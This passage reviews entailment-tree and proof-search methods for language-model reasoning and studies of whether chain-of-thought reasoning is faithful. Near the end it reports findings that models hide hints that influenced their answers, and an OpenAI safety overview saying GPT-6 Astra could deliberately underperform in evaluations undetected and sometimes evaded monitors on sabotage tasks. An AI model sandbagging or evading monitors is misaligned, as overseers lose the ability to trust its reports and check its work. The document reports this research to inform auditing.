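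METGEN has separate modules for three kinds of inference (substitution, conjunction and applying a rule), each in a forward and a backward version. A controller receives the hypothesis, scores the possible steps and keeps the ten most promising partial trees after each round. When the input included distractors, METGEN matched the full reference tree for 28.0 percent of test questions with a separate model for each module. A smaller version, with one model for all six modules, scored 27.7 percent. The 11-billion-parameter EntailmentWriter, about eleven times the size of the smaller version, scored 25.6 percent.

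METGEN improved individual steps much more than whole trees. Hong and colleagues' raters judged 70 percent of its steps valid, against 38 percent of EntailmentWriter's, and found that only 2 percent of METGEN's steps lacked a premise. The choice of steps affected the overall score far more than their direction did. Removing backward steps lowered the score from 28.0 to 27.0 percent, while replacing the controller with a simple measure of similarity to the hypothesis lowered it to 3.2 percent.

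### Backward chaining when the rules are given

Backward search is easier when the rules are already written down, as they are in ProofWriter's artificial theories. Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, built a program that runs the search itself and calls a language model, PaLM, for four small tasks. Take the earlier theory about Fiona, and suppose it also states that she is not rough, since this version of ProofWriter treats missing facts as unknown. To prove that Fiona is nice, LAMBADA proceeds as follows:

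1. It checks whether a stated fact settles the goal, and finds none.
2. It looks for rules whose conclusion matches the goal, and finds that people who are kind and quiet are nice.
3. It splits the goal into "Fiona is kind" and "Fiona is quiet", and repeats the procedure for each. The second is a stated fact, and the first leads to the rule about people who are young and not rough.
4. Once it has proved both parts, it checks whether the rule supports the goal or contradicts it. A rule that such people are *not* nice would have disproved the goal.

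If no rule works within a set depth, the answer is "unknown". Every step is relevant because it starts from the goal.

On five-step ProofWriter problems, LAMBADA gave 44 percent more correct answers than chain of thought and 56 percent more than Selection-Inference, a forward method. Selection-Inference often repeated itself. In 7 percent of the cases where it missed an existing proof, all five of its conclusions were the same sentence.

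Kazemi and colleagues also read 50 chains of thought that had ended in the right answer, and found a correct proof in only 28 percent of them. The most common fault was an invented fact or rule. Asking the model to write its chain of thought backwards, from the goal to the premises, made the proofs worse. LAMBADA's advantage therefore seems to come from giving the model one small task at a time, not just from the order of the steps.

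EntailmentBank has no complete list of rules to match against a goal, so a program that works backward from the goal has to write the missing premises or look for them in a collection of texts. METGEN writes one premise at a time and Entailer writes all of them, while NELLIE and TREEWISE search texts. Either approach also needs a way to check that the new premises are true.

### A generator with a separate verifier

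Yang and colleagues' system, NLProofS, gives the hypothesis to a prover, which proposes proof steps. A second model, the step verifier, scores the steps to catch invalid ones, and a search assembles the best proof.

The prover, a version of T5, receives the hypothesis, the available sentences and a partial proof, and proposes several next steps. Yang and colleagues trained it on partial proofs cut from the reference trees. Simple checks discard any step that is badly formed or uses a premise not yet available.

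The verifier, based on RoBERTa, receives only the premises and conclusion of one step and gives the step a score between 0 and 1. Its input includes the hypothesis only when that is the step's conclusion, so a date that appears only in the hypothesis can't raise the score of an earlier step.

Training the verifier required examples of invalid steps, which EntailmentBank does not contain. Yang and colleagues made them automatically by damaging the reference steps. Applied to the step that concludes "eruptions block sunlight" from the two sentences about ash, their method could:

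- remove a premise, such as "ash blocks sunlight";
- replace a premise with a similar but unhelpful sentence, such as "eruptions emit lava";
- replace the conclusion with a copy of a premise, such as "eruptions produce ash clouds".

This saves much manual labelling, but the labels are guesses. If an annotator's step includes a premise that every reader already knows, most people would accept the step without that premise, but the verifier learns to reject the shortened step. A step that merely repeats a premise is technically valid but labelled invalid, so the verifier learns a mixture of validity and usefulness. The valid examples also include the annotators' weak steps, such as the one about animal shells.

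### The proof graph and one round of search

NLProofS stores what it has found in a proof graph. The graph contains the available sentences, the intermediate conclusions, the hypothesis and the steps that connect them. Each conclusion keeps only the best step found for it so far. Available sentences have a score of 1. If a step *s* derives a conclusion *u* from premises *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, then

score(*u*) = min(score(*s*), score(*v*₁), …, score(*v*ₙ)).

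The score of a step is the average of the verifier's score and the prover's own probability for that step. A conclusion's score is the lowest score among the steps beneath it. The search starts with a single proof, which the prover writes by choosing its most probable step each time.

Suppose this first attempt at the eruption tree goes wrong (the numbers here are invented). The prover concludes "eruptions block sunlight" from the sentences about ash clouds and lava, and leaves out the fact that ash blocks sunlight. It gives this step 0.70, but the verifier gives it 0.10, so the step scores 0.40. The next step combines that conclusion with "plants will die without sunlight" to reach the hypothesis, and scores 0.90. The graph then has these scores:

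- "Eruptions block sunlight": min(0.40, 1, 1) = 0.40
- Hypothesis: min(0.90, 0.40, 1) = 0.40

Each round of the search picks a random part of the graph as a partial proof and asks the prover for possible next steps. Suppose this round starts with no steps at all, and the prover proposes three:

| Premises | Conclusion | Prover | Verifier | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ash clouds; lava | eruptions block sunlight | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
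| ash clouds; ash blocks sunlight | eruptions block sunlight | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| lava; plants die without sunlight | hypothesis | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The first proposal is already in the graph, so it changes nothing. The second reaches the same conclusion as the old step with a score of min(0.78, 1, 1) = 0.78, so it replaces that step, which scored 0.40. The third would prove the hypothesis directly, but its score is only 0.20, so the program ignores it. The program then updates the scores of everything above the new step, and the hypothesis's score rises from 0.40 to min(0.90, 0.78, 1) = 0.78. The prover scored the bad step higher than its replacement, 0.70 to 0.60, so without the verifier the bad step would have stayed.

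Improving the step to the hypothesis would now make no difference, because the step beneath it limits the proof's score. Taking the minimum also rules out circular arguments. A conclusion never scores higher than any of its premises, so the program would ignore a step that used the conclusion to support one of them, because that step could not raise the premise's score. The search ends when a round changes nothing, and the program returns the best proof of the hypothesis it has found.

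### How much the verifier and the search add

When the input included distractors, NLProofS matched the full reference tree for 33.3 percent of test questions. Yang and colleagues compare this with a previous best of 27.7 percent, the score of METGEN's smaller version. EntailmentWriter scored 20.9 percent at the same size as NLProofS's prover.

Part of the lead over METGEN may come from the scoring, which penalizes METGEN for writing only steps with two premises. But NLProofS also chose exactly the right leaves more often, for 58.8 percent of questions compared with 46.1 percent, and this score does not depend on how a tree is divided into steps. Without distractors, NLProofS led only narrowly, with 38.9 percent to METGEN's 36.5 percent. On the full corpus, METGEN was slightly ahead, with 8.6 percent to 6.9 percent.

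To find out where the improvement came from, Yang and colleagues removed parts of the program and repeated the test with distractors:

| Version | Trees matching the reference | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full NLProofS | 33.3% | 4.4 |
| Search without the verifier's score | 31.9% | 3.3 |
| Search without the prover's score | 29.7% | 4.6 |
| Step by step, no search | 31.8% | 2.2 |
| Whole tree at once | 27.1% | 1.9 |

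Most of the gain came from writing the proof one step at a time. The search and the verifier together added 1.5 points, about the typical variation between training runs. Search with the verifier alone did worse than no search.

The verifier looks more useful when people judge the steps directly. Yang and colleagues rated a sample of 100 steps from each program and found 43 percent valid for EntailmentWriter, 65 percent for NLProofS without search, and 77 percent for the full NLProofS. The samples are small, so the gain from 65 to 77 percent could be partly chance. If it is real, the reference score reflects little of it.

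The verifier also matters more when the hypothesis may be false, as in RuleTaker, where NLProofS tries to prove both the hypothesis and its negation. A simple classifier then uses the two scores to decide whether the hypothesis is true, false or unknown. NLProofS got 99.3 percent of the answers right with the verifier's score, but only 67.0 percent without it. The prover was trained only on valid steps, so it hadn't learned to give bad proofs a low probability. A weak judge who doesn't know whether a claim is true faces the same problem in ordinary English, where verifiers are less accurate than on RuleTaker's simple sentences.

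The verifier can only choose among steps the prover proposes, and a further experiment suggests that the prover was the main bottleneck. When Yang and colleagues added the correct reference steps to the prover's proposals, the score on their validation questions rose from 37.1 to 66.3 percent. Making the verifier give every reference step the maximum score, without changing the proposals, raised the result by only 0.8 points.

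The share of questions whose proofs had exactly the right leaves dropped sharply once the reference proof had more than one or two steps, though search helped more on long proofs than on short ones. NLProofS also produced slightly longer proofs than the versions without search. Its proofs averaged 2.9 steps, compared with 2.7 for the step-by-step version and 3.2 for the references.

### The cost of search

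Search doubled the time NLProofS took per question. SCSearch never took more than 5 seconds, but only because it stopped after 20 steps. The time needed for an exhaustive search grows exponentially with the size of the proof, so Bostrom and colleagues expect deeper trees to need better ways of choosing pairs.

Search takes more compute when each call goes to a very large model. LAMBADA made 3.8 times fewer calls than Selection-Inference on one-step problems and 11.8 times fewer on five-step problems, partly because it stores the results for goals it has already tried. It still made many more calls than chain of thought, which needs one. Each call also depends on the previous call's result, so LAMBADA can't easily run them in parallel.

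Whether the extra calls are worthwhile depends on how well the program can tell good steps from bad ones. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of search methods for large language models, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that search helps most when the final result can be checked reliably, as with numerical answers in mathematics or computer code that can be tested. Gains of 10 to 40 percent over writing a single solution are common in those fields. For open-ended tasks where nobody can verify the answer, the typical gain over a strong model without search is close to zero, according to the survey.

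Search can also make answers worse if the evaluator's scores are only loosely related to correctness. It then selects whatever the evaluator scores too highly, and accuracy can fall as the search continues. Wei and colleagues also report little benefit on easy or short problems, where they often prefer methods that need less computation, such as writing a few complete solutions and choosing the most common answer.

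The survey gives no figures for its claim about open-ended tasks, and the main studies it cites on unreliable evaluators date from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about the reasoning models of 2026. However, its account fits the results for NLProofS. The NLProofS verifier was highly accurate on RuleTaker and made a large difference there, but it added little to the reference score on EntailmentBank. A stronger generator would propose better steps, but a longer search would have more chances to find an invalid step that the verifier accepts.

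## Whether the tree shows why the model gave its answer (2022 to 2026)

EntailmentWriter can't show why a model chose its answer, because Dalvi and colleagues gave it the answer as part of the hypothesis. METGEN, SCSearch and NLProofS also start from a hypothesis. If someone attached one of these programs to a question-answering model, the program would look for a tree to support whatever answer the model had picked, even if the model had picked it only because it was the longest option.

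One way around this is to build the proof first and make the program take its answer from the proof.

### Inference that never sees the question

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, described a program of this kind, the forward method that LAMBADA later outperformed. The program splits each step between two calls to a language model. The selection call receives the question and the available sentences (the context) and picks a few that belong together. The inference call receives only those sentences and writes a conclusion that follows from them. The program adds the conclusion to the context and starts again. After a fixed number of steps, it takes the last conclusion as its answer.

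If *q* is the question and *C*ₖ the context at step *k*, the selection *s*ₖ and the inference *i*ₖ are

*s*ₖ = Select(*q*, *C*ₖ), *i*ₖ = Infer(*s*ₖ), *C*ₖ₊₁ = *C*ₖ ∪ {*i*ₖ}.

The question appears only in the first equation. A model that isn't given the question can't write a conclusion to suit it, which EntailmentWriter did in the example about the new moon in June.

In one of their problems, the question is what colour Greg is. The given facts are that Greg is a lion, Brian is a lion and Brian is white. The program first selects the two sentences about Brian and infers that lions are often white. It then combines this with "Greg is a lion" and infers that Greg is white. A reader can see that the answer is based on a single example, Brian, and decide how much to trust it.

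Creswell and colleagues call such a trace *causal*, because each step depends on the one before. They contrast it with post-hoc rationalization, where a model writes an explanation alongside or after its answer, and the answer doesn't depend on the explanation. They place chain of thought between the two, since the reasoning comes first but nothing forces the model to use it.

The restriction did not make the answers less accurate. On ten logical reasoning tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters got 58.8 percent right with Selection-Inference. With chain of thought, the same model got 41.3 percent right and a model forty times larger got 44.0 percent.

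### Connected and valid traces

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, extended the program and defined what its output should look like. A reasoning step is a pair ⟨*s*, *i*⟩, where *s* is a set of selected statements and *i* is the inference. A trace is a context *C* together with a sequence of steps. They then define two properties:

- A trace is *connected* if every selected statement is either in *C* or is the inference of an earlier step.
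- A trace is *valid* if it is connected and the inference of every step follows logically from that step's selection.

Every leaf premise in a connected trace therefore comes from the context, and each conclusion is derived before it is used. A valid trace corresponds to a valid tree with the same restriction.

The extended program has four parts, each a separately trained language model. One of its questions asks what would most effectively reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport, and one option is "increasing the number of runways at the airport".

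Like EntailmentWriter, the selection model refers to sentences only by label, so it can't change a premise or make one up. Here it picks two sentences: a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes, and airports have runways. The inference model combines them into the conclusion that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. A second step adds the premise that congestion usually decreases as the number of pathways increases, which leads to the conclusion that congestion usually decreases as the number of runways increases.

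After each step, a third model, the *halter*, reads the question and the latest inference and decides whether the inference is enough to answer the question. If it is, the halter receives the inference and the answer options, without the question, and picks the option that best matches the inference. If no inference is enough after a set number of steps, the program answers "unknown".

The fourth model is the *value function*, which estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. It guides a beam search, which explores several traces at once. The program generates *P* possible first steps and keeps the best *B*. It then generates *P* continuations of each, keeps the best *B* of these *B* × *P* traces, and repeats this until every remaining trace has halted. For training, Creswell and Shanahan made bad steps by swapping a correct premise for a random one and letting the inference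 model write a conclusion. A step counted as correct only if it was valid and lay on the shortest known proof. The value function therefore learns a mixture of validity and usefulness, as the verifier in NLProofS does.

These are the percentages of correct answers on ProofWriter:

| Program | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter, trained to add an answer | 50.4 | 55.3 | 52.2 | 56.0 |
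| Proof and answer in one output | 70.9 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 60.4 |
| Selection, inference and halter | 98.3 | 94.1 | 82.4 | 38.4 |
| The same with search | 99.4 | 98.1 | 92.0 | 63.4 |

The correct answer was always "true" or "false", so guessing would score 50 percent. The program without search did worse than that at depth 5 because it often answered "unknown", which the programs in the first two rows could not do. When it answered "true" or "false", it was almost always right, at every depth.

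On EntailmentBank questions with distractors, the program with search got 72.9 percent right. A version that kept the halter and the search but wrote its proofs freely got 76.2 percent, though it made up facts in 40 percent of problems.

### Taking the premises away

If an answer really comes from the proof, it should disappear when the premises do. Creswell and Shanahan tested this by giving each program a random context from another EntailmentBank question. On ProofWriter, they kept the rules but removed the facts, which made a valid proof impossible. They ran both tests without search, and the percentages of correct answers were:

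| Program | EntailmentBank, right context | EntailmentBank, random context | ProofWriter, facts and rules | ProofWriter, rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, inference and halter | 72.4 | 9.4 | 78.3 | 29.5 |
| Proof and answer in one output | 64.6 | 30.0 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| EntailmentWriter, trained to add an answer | 50.0 | 23.0 | 53.5 | 53.4 |

The 9.4 percent looks much better than the other two programs' 30.0 and 23.0 percent partly because the program with the halter could answer "unknown". The EntailmentBank test shows that this program usually declined to answer when it had nothing to reason from. It doesn't show that the other two were answering from memory, because a program that has to pick one of four options will be right about 25 percent of the time by luck.

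On ProofWriter, the other two programs scored almost the same without the facts, so their answers did not depend much on the proof. The program with the halter answered "unknown" for 69.7 percent of the problems. It answered 29.5 percent correctly, so nearly all its other answers were right, although no valid proof existed. It must have been able to get those answers from the rules alone. Creswell and Shanahan suspect that the second program looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the question. The selection model could do the same, and the inference model might then write down the rule's conclusion without the facts that the rule requires. In that case the answer would come from the trace, even though the trace was not a proof.

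The system that splits selection from inference invented facts in 1 percent of EntailmentBank problems without distractors and in none with them. The program that wrote a proof and an answer together did so in 10 percent without distractors and 60 percent with them. EntailmentWriter, which doesn't split selection from inference, invented facts in 3 percent and none, so the low rates are due to the labels rather than the split.

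Labels keep a trace connected, but they don't make its steps valid. Given the right premises, the inference model produced the reference conclusion almost every time on ProofWriter, but on EntailmentBank only 64 percent of its conclusions were close enough to the reference to pass the BLEURT threshold. Some of the rest were probably valid but worded differently. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes faithful traces, which show the steps the program followed, from valid ones, whose steps are logically correct.

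Creswell and Shanahan call a system "faithful" if its computations mirror the definition of logical validity. In *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (2023), a tree has "hypothesis faithfulness" if its conclusion supports the selected option, even if that option is wrong. "Faithful" has a similar meaning in the paper on Entailer, a tree-building program.

### How a guess can choose the premises

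The inference model is not given the question, but the selection model and the value function are, so they can steer the proof towards an answer the model already favours.

Suppose the question is whether eruptions help or harm crops, and the context contains four facts: ash blocks sunlight, crops need sunlight, ash adds minerals to the soil, and crops need minerals. A selection model that is biased towards "harm" picks the first two. The inference model, which isn't given the question, draws a reasonable conclusion from them, and the halter matches that conclusion to "harm". The answer came from the trace, and removing those premises would change it, but the trace doesn't show why the program picked the sentences about sunlight instead of the ones about minerals. A reader would need the whole context to notice the omission.

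The iterative ProofWriter avoids this problem because it isn't given the question, but that is impractical with ordinary sentences. Creswell and Shanahan's design limits the ways a guess can affect the answer, which is an improvement over writing a tree after answering. However, their tests don't measure how often a guess decides which premises the program selects.

### Biases, corrupted reasoning and hints

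Researchers have developed several ways to test whether a chain of thought is faithful. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues in the input and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned them. If A is the right option in every worked example, for instance, a model may also pick A for the next question but give other reasons for its choice.

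Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut short or corrupted a model's chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the part that was removed or corrupted. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied both tests to a method closer to a tree, in which the model splits a question into smaller ones. Corrupting that reasoning changed the answer much more often than corrupting a chain of thought did.

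Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before a separate final answer. They found that the chain of thought can leave out a hint that influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that some models mention a hint in their thinking but not in their answer. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in its thinking 93.0 percent of the time and never in its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged them 97.8 percent of the time in its thinking and 5.3 percent in its answers. A tree that a reasoning model writes as its final output would probably leave out hints as these answers do, so a reader who sees only the tree may miss a hint that the thinking mentions.

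The overall rate of faithful reasoning in such studies depends on the method of counting. In *Lie to Me*, one classifier labeled 69.7 percent of the reasoning faithful and another labeled 82.6 percent.

### Looking inside the model

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared models' written reasoning with their internal state. After each step, they estimated how strongly the internal state favoured the correct answer and checked whether the text had stated the answer yet. Across nine open models, the two agreed on 61.9 percent of steps. In 58.0 percent of the mismatches they detected, the internal estimate had already settled but the model kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps had almost no effect on accuracy.

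One of their seven benchmarks was PrOntoQA, which uses short logical proofs. Agreement on it ranged from 49.5 to 91.4 percent, depending on the model. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay* (2026) reports that a Gemma model answered the same problems more accurately after its reasoning had been corrupted. By contrast, a DeepSeek model solving school mathematics problems depended on its reasoning.

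Steps that come after the answer can still be valid. A person may see the solution to a puzzle at once and then write out a good proof for somebody else. Li and colleagues measured when the answer formed and did not measure whether the proof was valid.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, found that their models relied more on the written steps. They gave small models chains of two to six lookups about invented names, where each step gives the name needed for the next. They then replaced the model's internal activations at one written step with activations from a run in which that step had a different name. If the model uses the step, its final answer should change to match the new name. For Qwen3-4B, this happened in 76.9 percent of cases, compared with 11.3 percent when they replaced activations at a random position in the same way.

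Simply editing the name in the text changed the answer in 88.2 percent of cases, about 11 points more. Editing can therefore make reasoning look more faithful than it is, perhaps because a model rereading the altered text follows the new name even if it had not relied on the original. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used its written steps less, and the share fell from 68.4 percent with two lookups to 29.7 percent with six.

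*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026) also found evidence that the written reasoning reflects how a model reaches its answer. In controlled arithmetic problems, models had not worked out the answer when they started writing, and computed the intermediate results as they wrote.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning is faithful when a problem is too hard to solve without writing anything down. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require a chain of thought. But Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less as the problems got longer, and Li and colleagues found that agreement tended to be lower where chain of thought helped most. A rate measured on one model and task is therefore not a safe guide to another.

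*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that misleading reasoning occurs, but rarely, on ordinary questions with no planted cues. It recommends using chains of thought to flag unreliable answers, not to certify good ones. This seems right, since a chain of thought that mentions a shortcut is informative, but if none is mentioned, the model could have either taken no shortcut or left it out.

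OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could deliberately underperform in evaluations without monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

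These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The company still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. The same applies to entailment trees, because a model that can keep something out of free-form reasoning can also keep it out of a list of premises.

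### Edits to structured reasoning

No published study seems to have edited the steps of an entailment tree to see whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The nearest test, *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), covers four other kinds of structured reasoning. In each, a fixed rule determines the right answer from the structure. For example, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight criteria as true or false, and the score is the weighted total. If a researcher changes one mark, the score should change by a known amount.

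The other tasks use answers to sub-questions about a claim, a query over a table, and a record of a computer program's variables as it runs. The sub-questions are most like an entailment tree, since their answers together settle whether the claim is true. Across twelve models, the verdict matched the model's own sub-answers about 72 percent of the time, but matched both before and after an edit only about 49 percent of the time. The largest drop was in the computer-program task, where the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, fell from 74 to 16 percent. It could apparently work out the result from the program itself and ignored the altered record.

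Ignoring an edit that contradicts the rest of the input can be reasonable, since the edit may well be wrong. But Somov and colleagues also corrected structures that contained real mistakes, and the models generally followed those corrections less often than they followed planted errors. Someone who fixes a bad step in a model's reasoning therefore can't assume the answer will improve. Telling the models to treat the structure as authoritative helped only in some cases.

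Results were much better when the model had to pass its structure to a tool that computed the answer. The gap between the two scores then nearly disappeared in most cases. The halter also tries to make the answer depend on the final inference, but the tool enforces this more strictly. However, the tool only guarantees that the answer follows from the structure, and the model may still have filled in the structure to produce a particular answer.

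The study used open models from 2024 and 2025 with any built-in reasoning mode switched off, so current reasoning models may behave differently. The method would also work on trees. A researcher could change one leaf so that the hypothesis no longer follows, give the altered tree back to the model, and check whether its response still supports its original answer. To test whether a hint steers the program's choice of premises, the researcher could add one to the question and record whether the selection changes.

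### Checking a proof without knowing its history

One reply is that a reader can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Mathematicians often believe a theorem long before they can prove it, and this doesn't make the proof less convincing. Likewise, a sound tree supports its hypothesis even if the model picked the answer for a bad reason.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) gives an example of such a check. It trained a model with rewards for correct final answers and no training signal for the steps. A theorem prover then checked about 89,000 statements in 1,768 of the model's correct solutions and found that 94.6 percent followed from the problem. This result doesn't depend on what happened inside the model, but it doesn't show that each statement followed from the ones just before it. The check is useful even when the answer is known to be right, because *Correct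 Answers, Invalid Traces* found that correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems often come with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems.

So the reply works when the question is whether an answer has support, as long as the checker is reliable. If it isn't, how the model arrived at the tree matters again. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 5 percent of bad trees. If a model reasons its way to one tree and submits it, a bad tree has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the model settles on a false answer first and then tries twenty different bad trees, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, assuming that the errors are independent. The checker receives the same tree in both cases, but acceptance is much weaker evidence in the second, so it would help to know how many trees the model tried.

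The reply is much weaker when the reader wants to predict what the model will do next. A model that compares bids to build a bridge might tend to favour the first company listed. It recommends that company and gives a tree as support: the company has built six similar bridges, all are in good condition, and a company with such a record is qualified. Every leaf may be true and every step valid, but the model would have recommended another company if the list had been in a different order, and the reader could not tell this from the tree. Shuffling the list and running the model again would quickly reveal the bias.

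The reply also fails when the tree leaves out evidence that matters. The first company may be under investigation for bribery, or a rival may have built sixty bridges at half the price. Neither fact makes the step to "qualified" invalid, but either could change the decision, so the recommendation is defeasible. An author who chose the answer first has a reason to stop looking for such evidence once the tree is finished.

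A judge can't find evidence missing from a tree by checking its steps more carefully. Asking the same model for the best tree for each rival bid helps, since one tree may include facts that another leaves out. The model could still omit a fact from every tree, so someone other than the model needs access to the full set of documents.

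## Trees built from what the model itself believes (2021 to 2026)

A model that writes premises from memory may write one that it would label false if asked about it separately. For example, it might support an answer with "copper is magnetic" and then answer "no" to "Is copper magnetic?" Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to prevent this by building proofs only from sentences that the model believes, meaning that it answers "yes" when asked whether they are true. Such a belief can still be false.

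This work began with *BeliefBank*, in which Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) expected a system that believes eagles are birds to give the same answer however the question is worded, and to get the implications right, such as that eagles lay eggs. Macaw, the question-answering model they tested, fell well short. It accepted about 98 percent of the true statements about animals and plants, but it also accepted many false ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom", so only about 54 percent of the statements it accepted were true.

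BeliefBank stores the model's answers and checks them against 2,612 rules taken from existing databases, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". In one case the model, Macaw, accepted both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate", but the rules don't allow both to be true. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as "a pine is a tree", so BeliefBank rejected "vertebrate". Corrections like this raised the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied from 72.5 to 96.0 percent, and the F1 score from 69.3 to 85.8 percent.

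The gain in F1 is partly a result of how the answer key was made, because Kassner and colleagues used the same rules to extend it from a smaller set of facts labelled by hand. The program also introduced errors. Macaw correctly rejected "a rat is a cat", but it accepted that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules link such traits to cats, and together they outweighed Macaw's correct answer, so the program reversed it.

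### Proofs from premises the model accepts

BeliefBank needs people to supply its rules. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, had the model propose the inferences as well. They trained a version of T5 to do three things:

- propose premises that may entail a given hypothesis;
- score a sentence from 0 to 1 for whether it is true;
- score a step from 0 to 1 for whether the premises entail the conclusion.

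The scores are needed because the model will propose premises for almost anything. When Tafjord and colleagues gave an early version, without scoring, the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, it wrote proofs like this one:

- A rabbit has six legs.
  - A rabbit is an animal.
  - Animals have six legs.

The step is valid, so only the score for "animals have six legs" can rule out this proof. The finished program discards a proof if any premise or the step itself scores below 0.5. To train the scoring, crowdworkers labelled thousands of premises and steps from bad proofs like this one.

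Each sentence has a direct score, which is the model's immediate judgment of whether it is true. If the program finds premises *p*₁ to *p*ₙ for a sentence *h*, the sentence also gets a proof score:

proof(*h*) = score(*p*₁) × … × score(*p*ₙ) × step(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ ⊨ *h*).

The sentence's score is the higher of its direct score and its proof score. But the hypothesis at the root always gets its proof score, so that the answer depends on the proof.

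In one of the paper's examples, the model was unsure whether a suit of armour conducts electricity but was confident of the premises from which this follows. With invented numbers, the search might go as follows, starting from a direct score of 0.60 for the hypothesis:

1. The model proposes "a suit of armour is made of metal" (direct score 0.80) and "metals conduct electricity" (0.98), and gives the step 0.96. The hypothesis has a proof score of 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.75.
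2. The program looks for a proof of the premise about armour. The model proposes "a suit of armour is made of steel" (0.98) and "steel is a metal" (0.99), with a step score of 0.98. The proof score is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.95, which is higher than 0.80, so the program keeps this branch.
3. The best proof of "metals conduct electricity" scores 0.90. This is lower than the direct score of 0.98, so the program discards the proof and the sentence becomes a leaf.
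4. The hypothesis now has a proof score of 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.89.

Entailer does this for every answer option and chooses the one whose hypothesis has the highest proof score. A branch ends when further premises would not make the model more confident, or at a set depth. A reader may still doubt the leaf, since the procedure does not account for what the reader knows.

On OBQA, a set of four-option science questions, Entailer got 75.2 percent right, the same as when the model chose the option with the highest direct score. On QuaRTz, which tests qualitative relationships, it scored 75.4 percent, compared with 74.1 percent for direct answers. The proofs didn't lower accuracy or noticeably improve it. Building trees up to three steps deep took about six minutes per question.

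On 51 of the 500 OBQA questions, the direct answer was right and Entailer's was wrong. Since the totals were similar, the proofs presumably corrected about as many answers as they made wrong. Tafjord and colleagues traced a third of these 51 failures to false beliefs, such as the belief that plants in a desert grow closer together to conserve water. Nearly half came from faulty reasoning. Some of those proofs looked reasonable, such as the argument that seeds are often found inside a strawberry because seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a kind of fruit.

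In a user study, six annotators compared Entailer's proofs with Macaw's explanations for 100 questions. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70 percent of Entailer's proofs and 34 percent of Macaw's explanations. They also judged about 90 percent of Entailer's premises correct.

However, all 100 answers were correct, the proofs had only one step, and the annotators worked at the institute that built the program. The study shows that people found the proofs clear, but it did not test whether they could tell a proof of a right answer from a proof of a wrong one. A weak judge needs to do that, and the strawberry example suggests it could be hard.

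### Repairing contradictory beliefs

Entailer evaluates each answer option separately, so it can accept a sentence in one proof and its negation in another. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) presented REFLEX, a program that looks for and repairs such contradictions. REFLEX uses Entailer's model to write premises for every answer option, then premises for those premises, and does the same for the negation of each sentence.

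The result is a *belief graph*, a network of sentences that the model has labelled true or false, joined by rules. The graph for each question has over 350 nodes on average. Some rules state that certain premises entail a conclusion. Others require exactly one of a sentence and its negation to be true. A third kind requires at least one answer option to be true, and preferably only one.

Nearly every label and rule has a weight, which is the penalty for changing the label or breaking the rule, but the requirement that at least one option be true is absolute. A program called a MaxSAT solver then finds the set of labels with the lowest total penalty.

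For example, the model accepted that heating ice causes it to melt, that melting ice results in a puddle, and that these two sentences entail "heating ice will leave a puddle". But it labelled that conclusion false. With invented weights, the possible repairs are:

| Repair | Cost |
|---|---|
| Accept "heating ice will leave a puddle" | 0.60 |
| Break the rule | 0.85 |
| Reject "melting ice will result in a puddle" | 0.90 |
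| Reject "heating ice will cause the ice to melt" | 0.95 |

The solver accepts the conclusion, which gives the right answer. In the full graph, a change may break other rules, so the solver has to evaluate all the penalties together.

REFLEX had the following effect on three sets of questions. Consistency is the percentage of rules with accepted premises whose conclusions are accepted too:

| Questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
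|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

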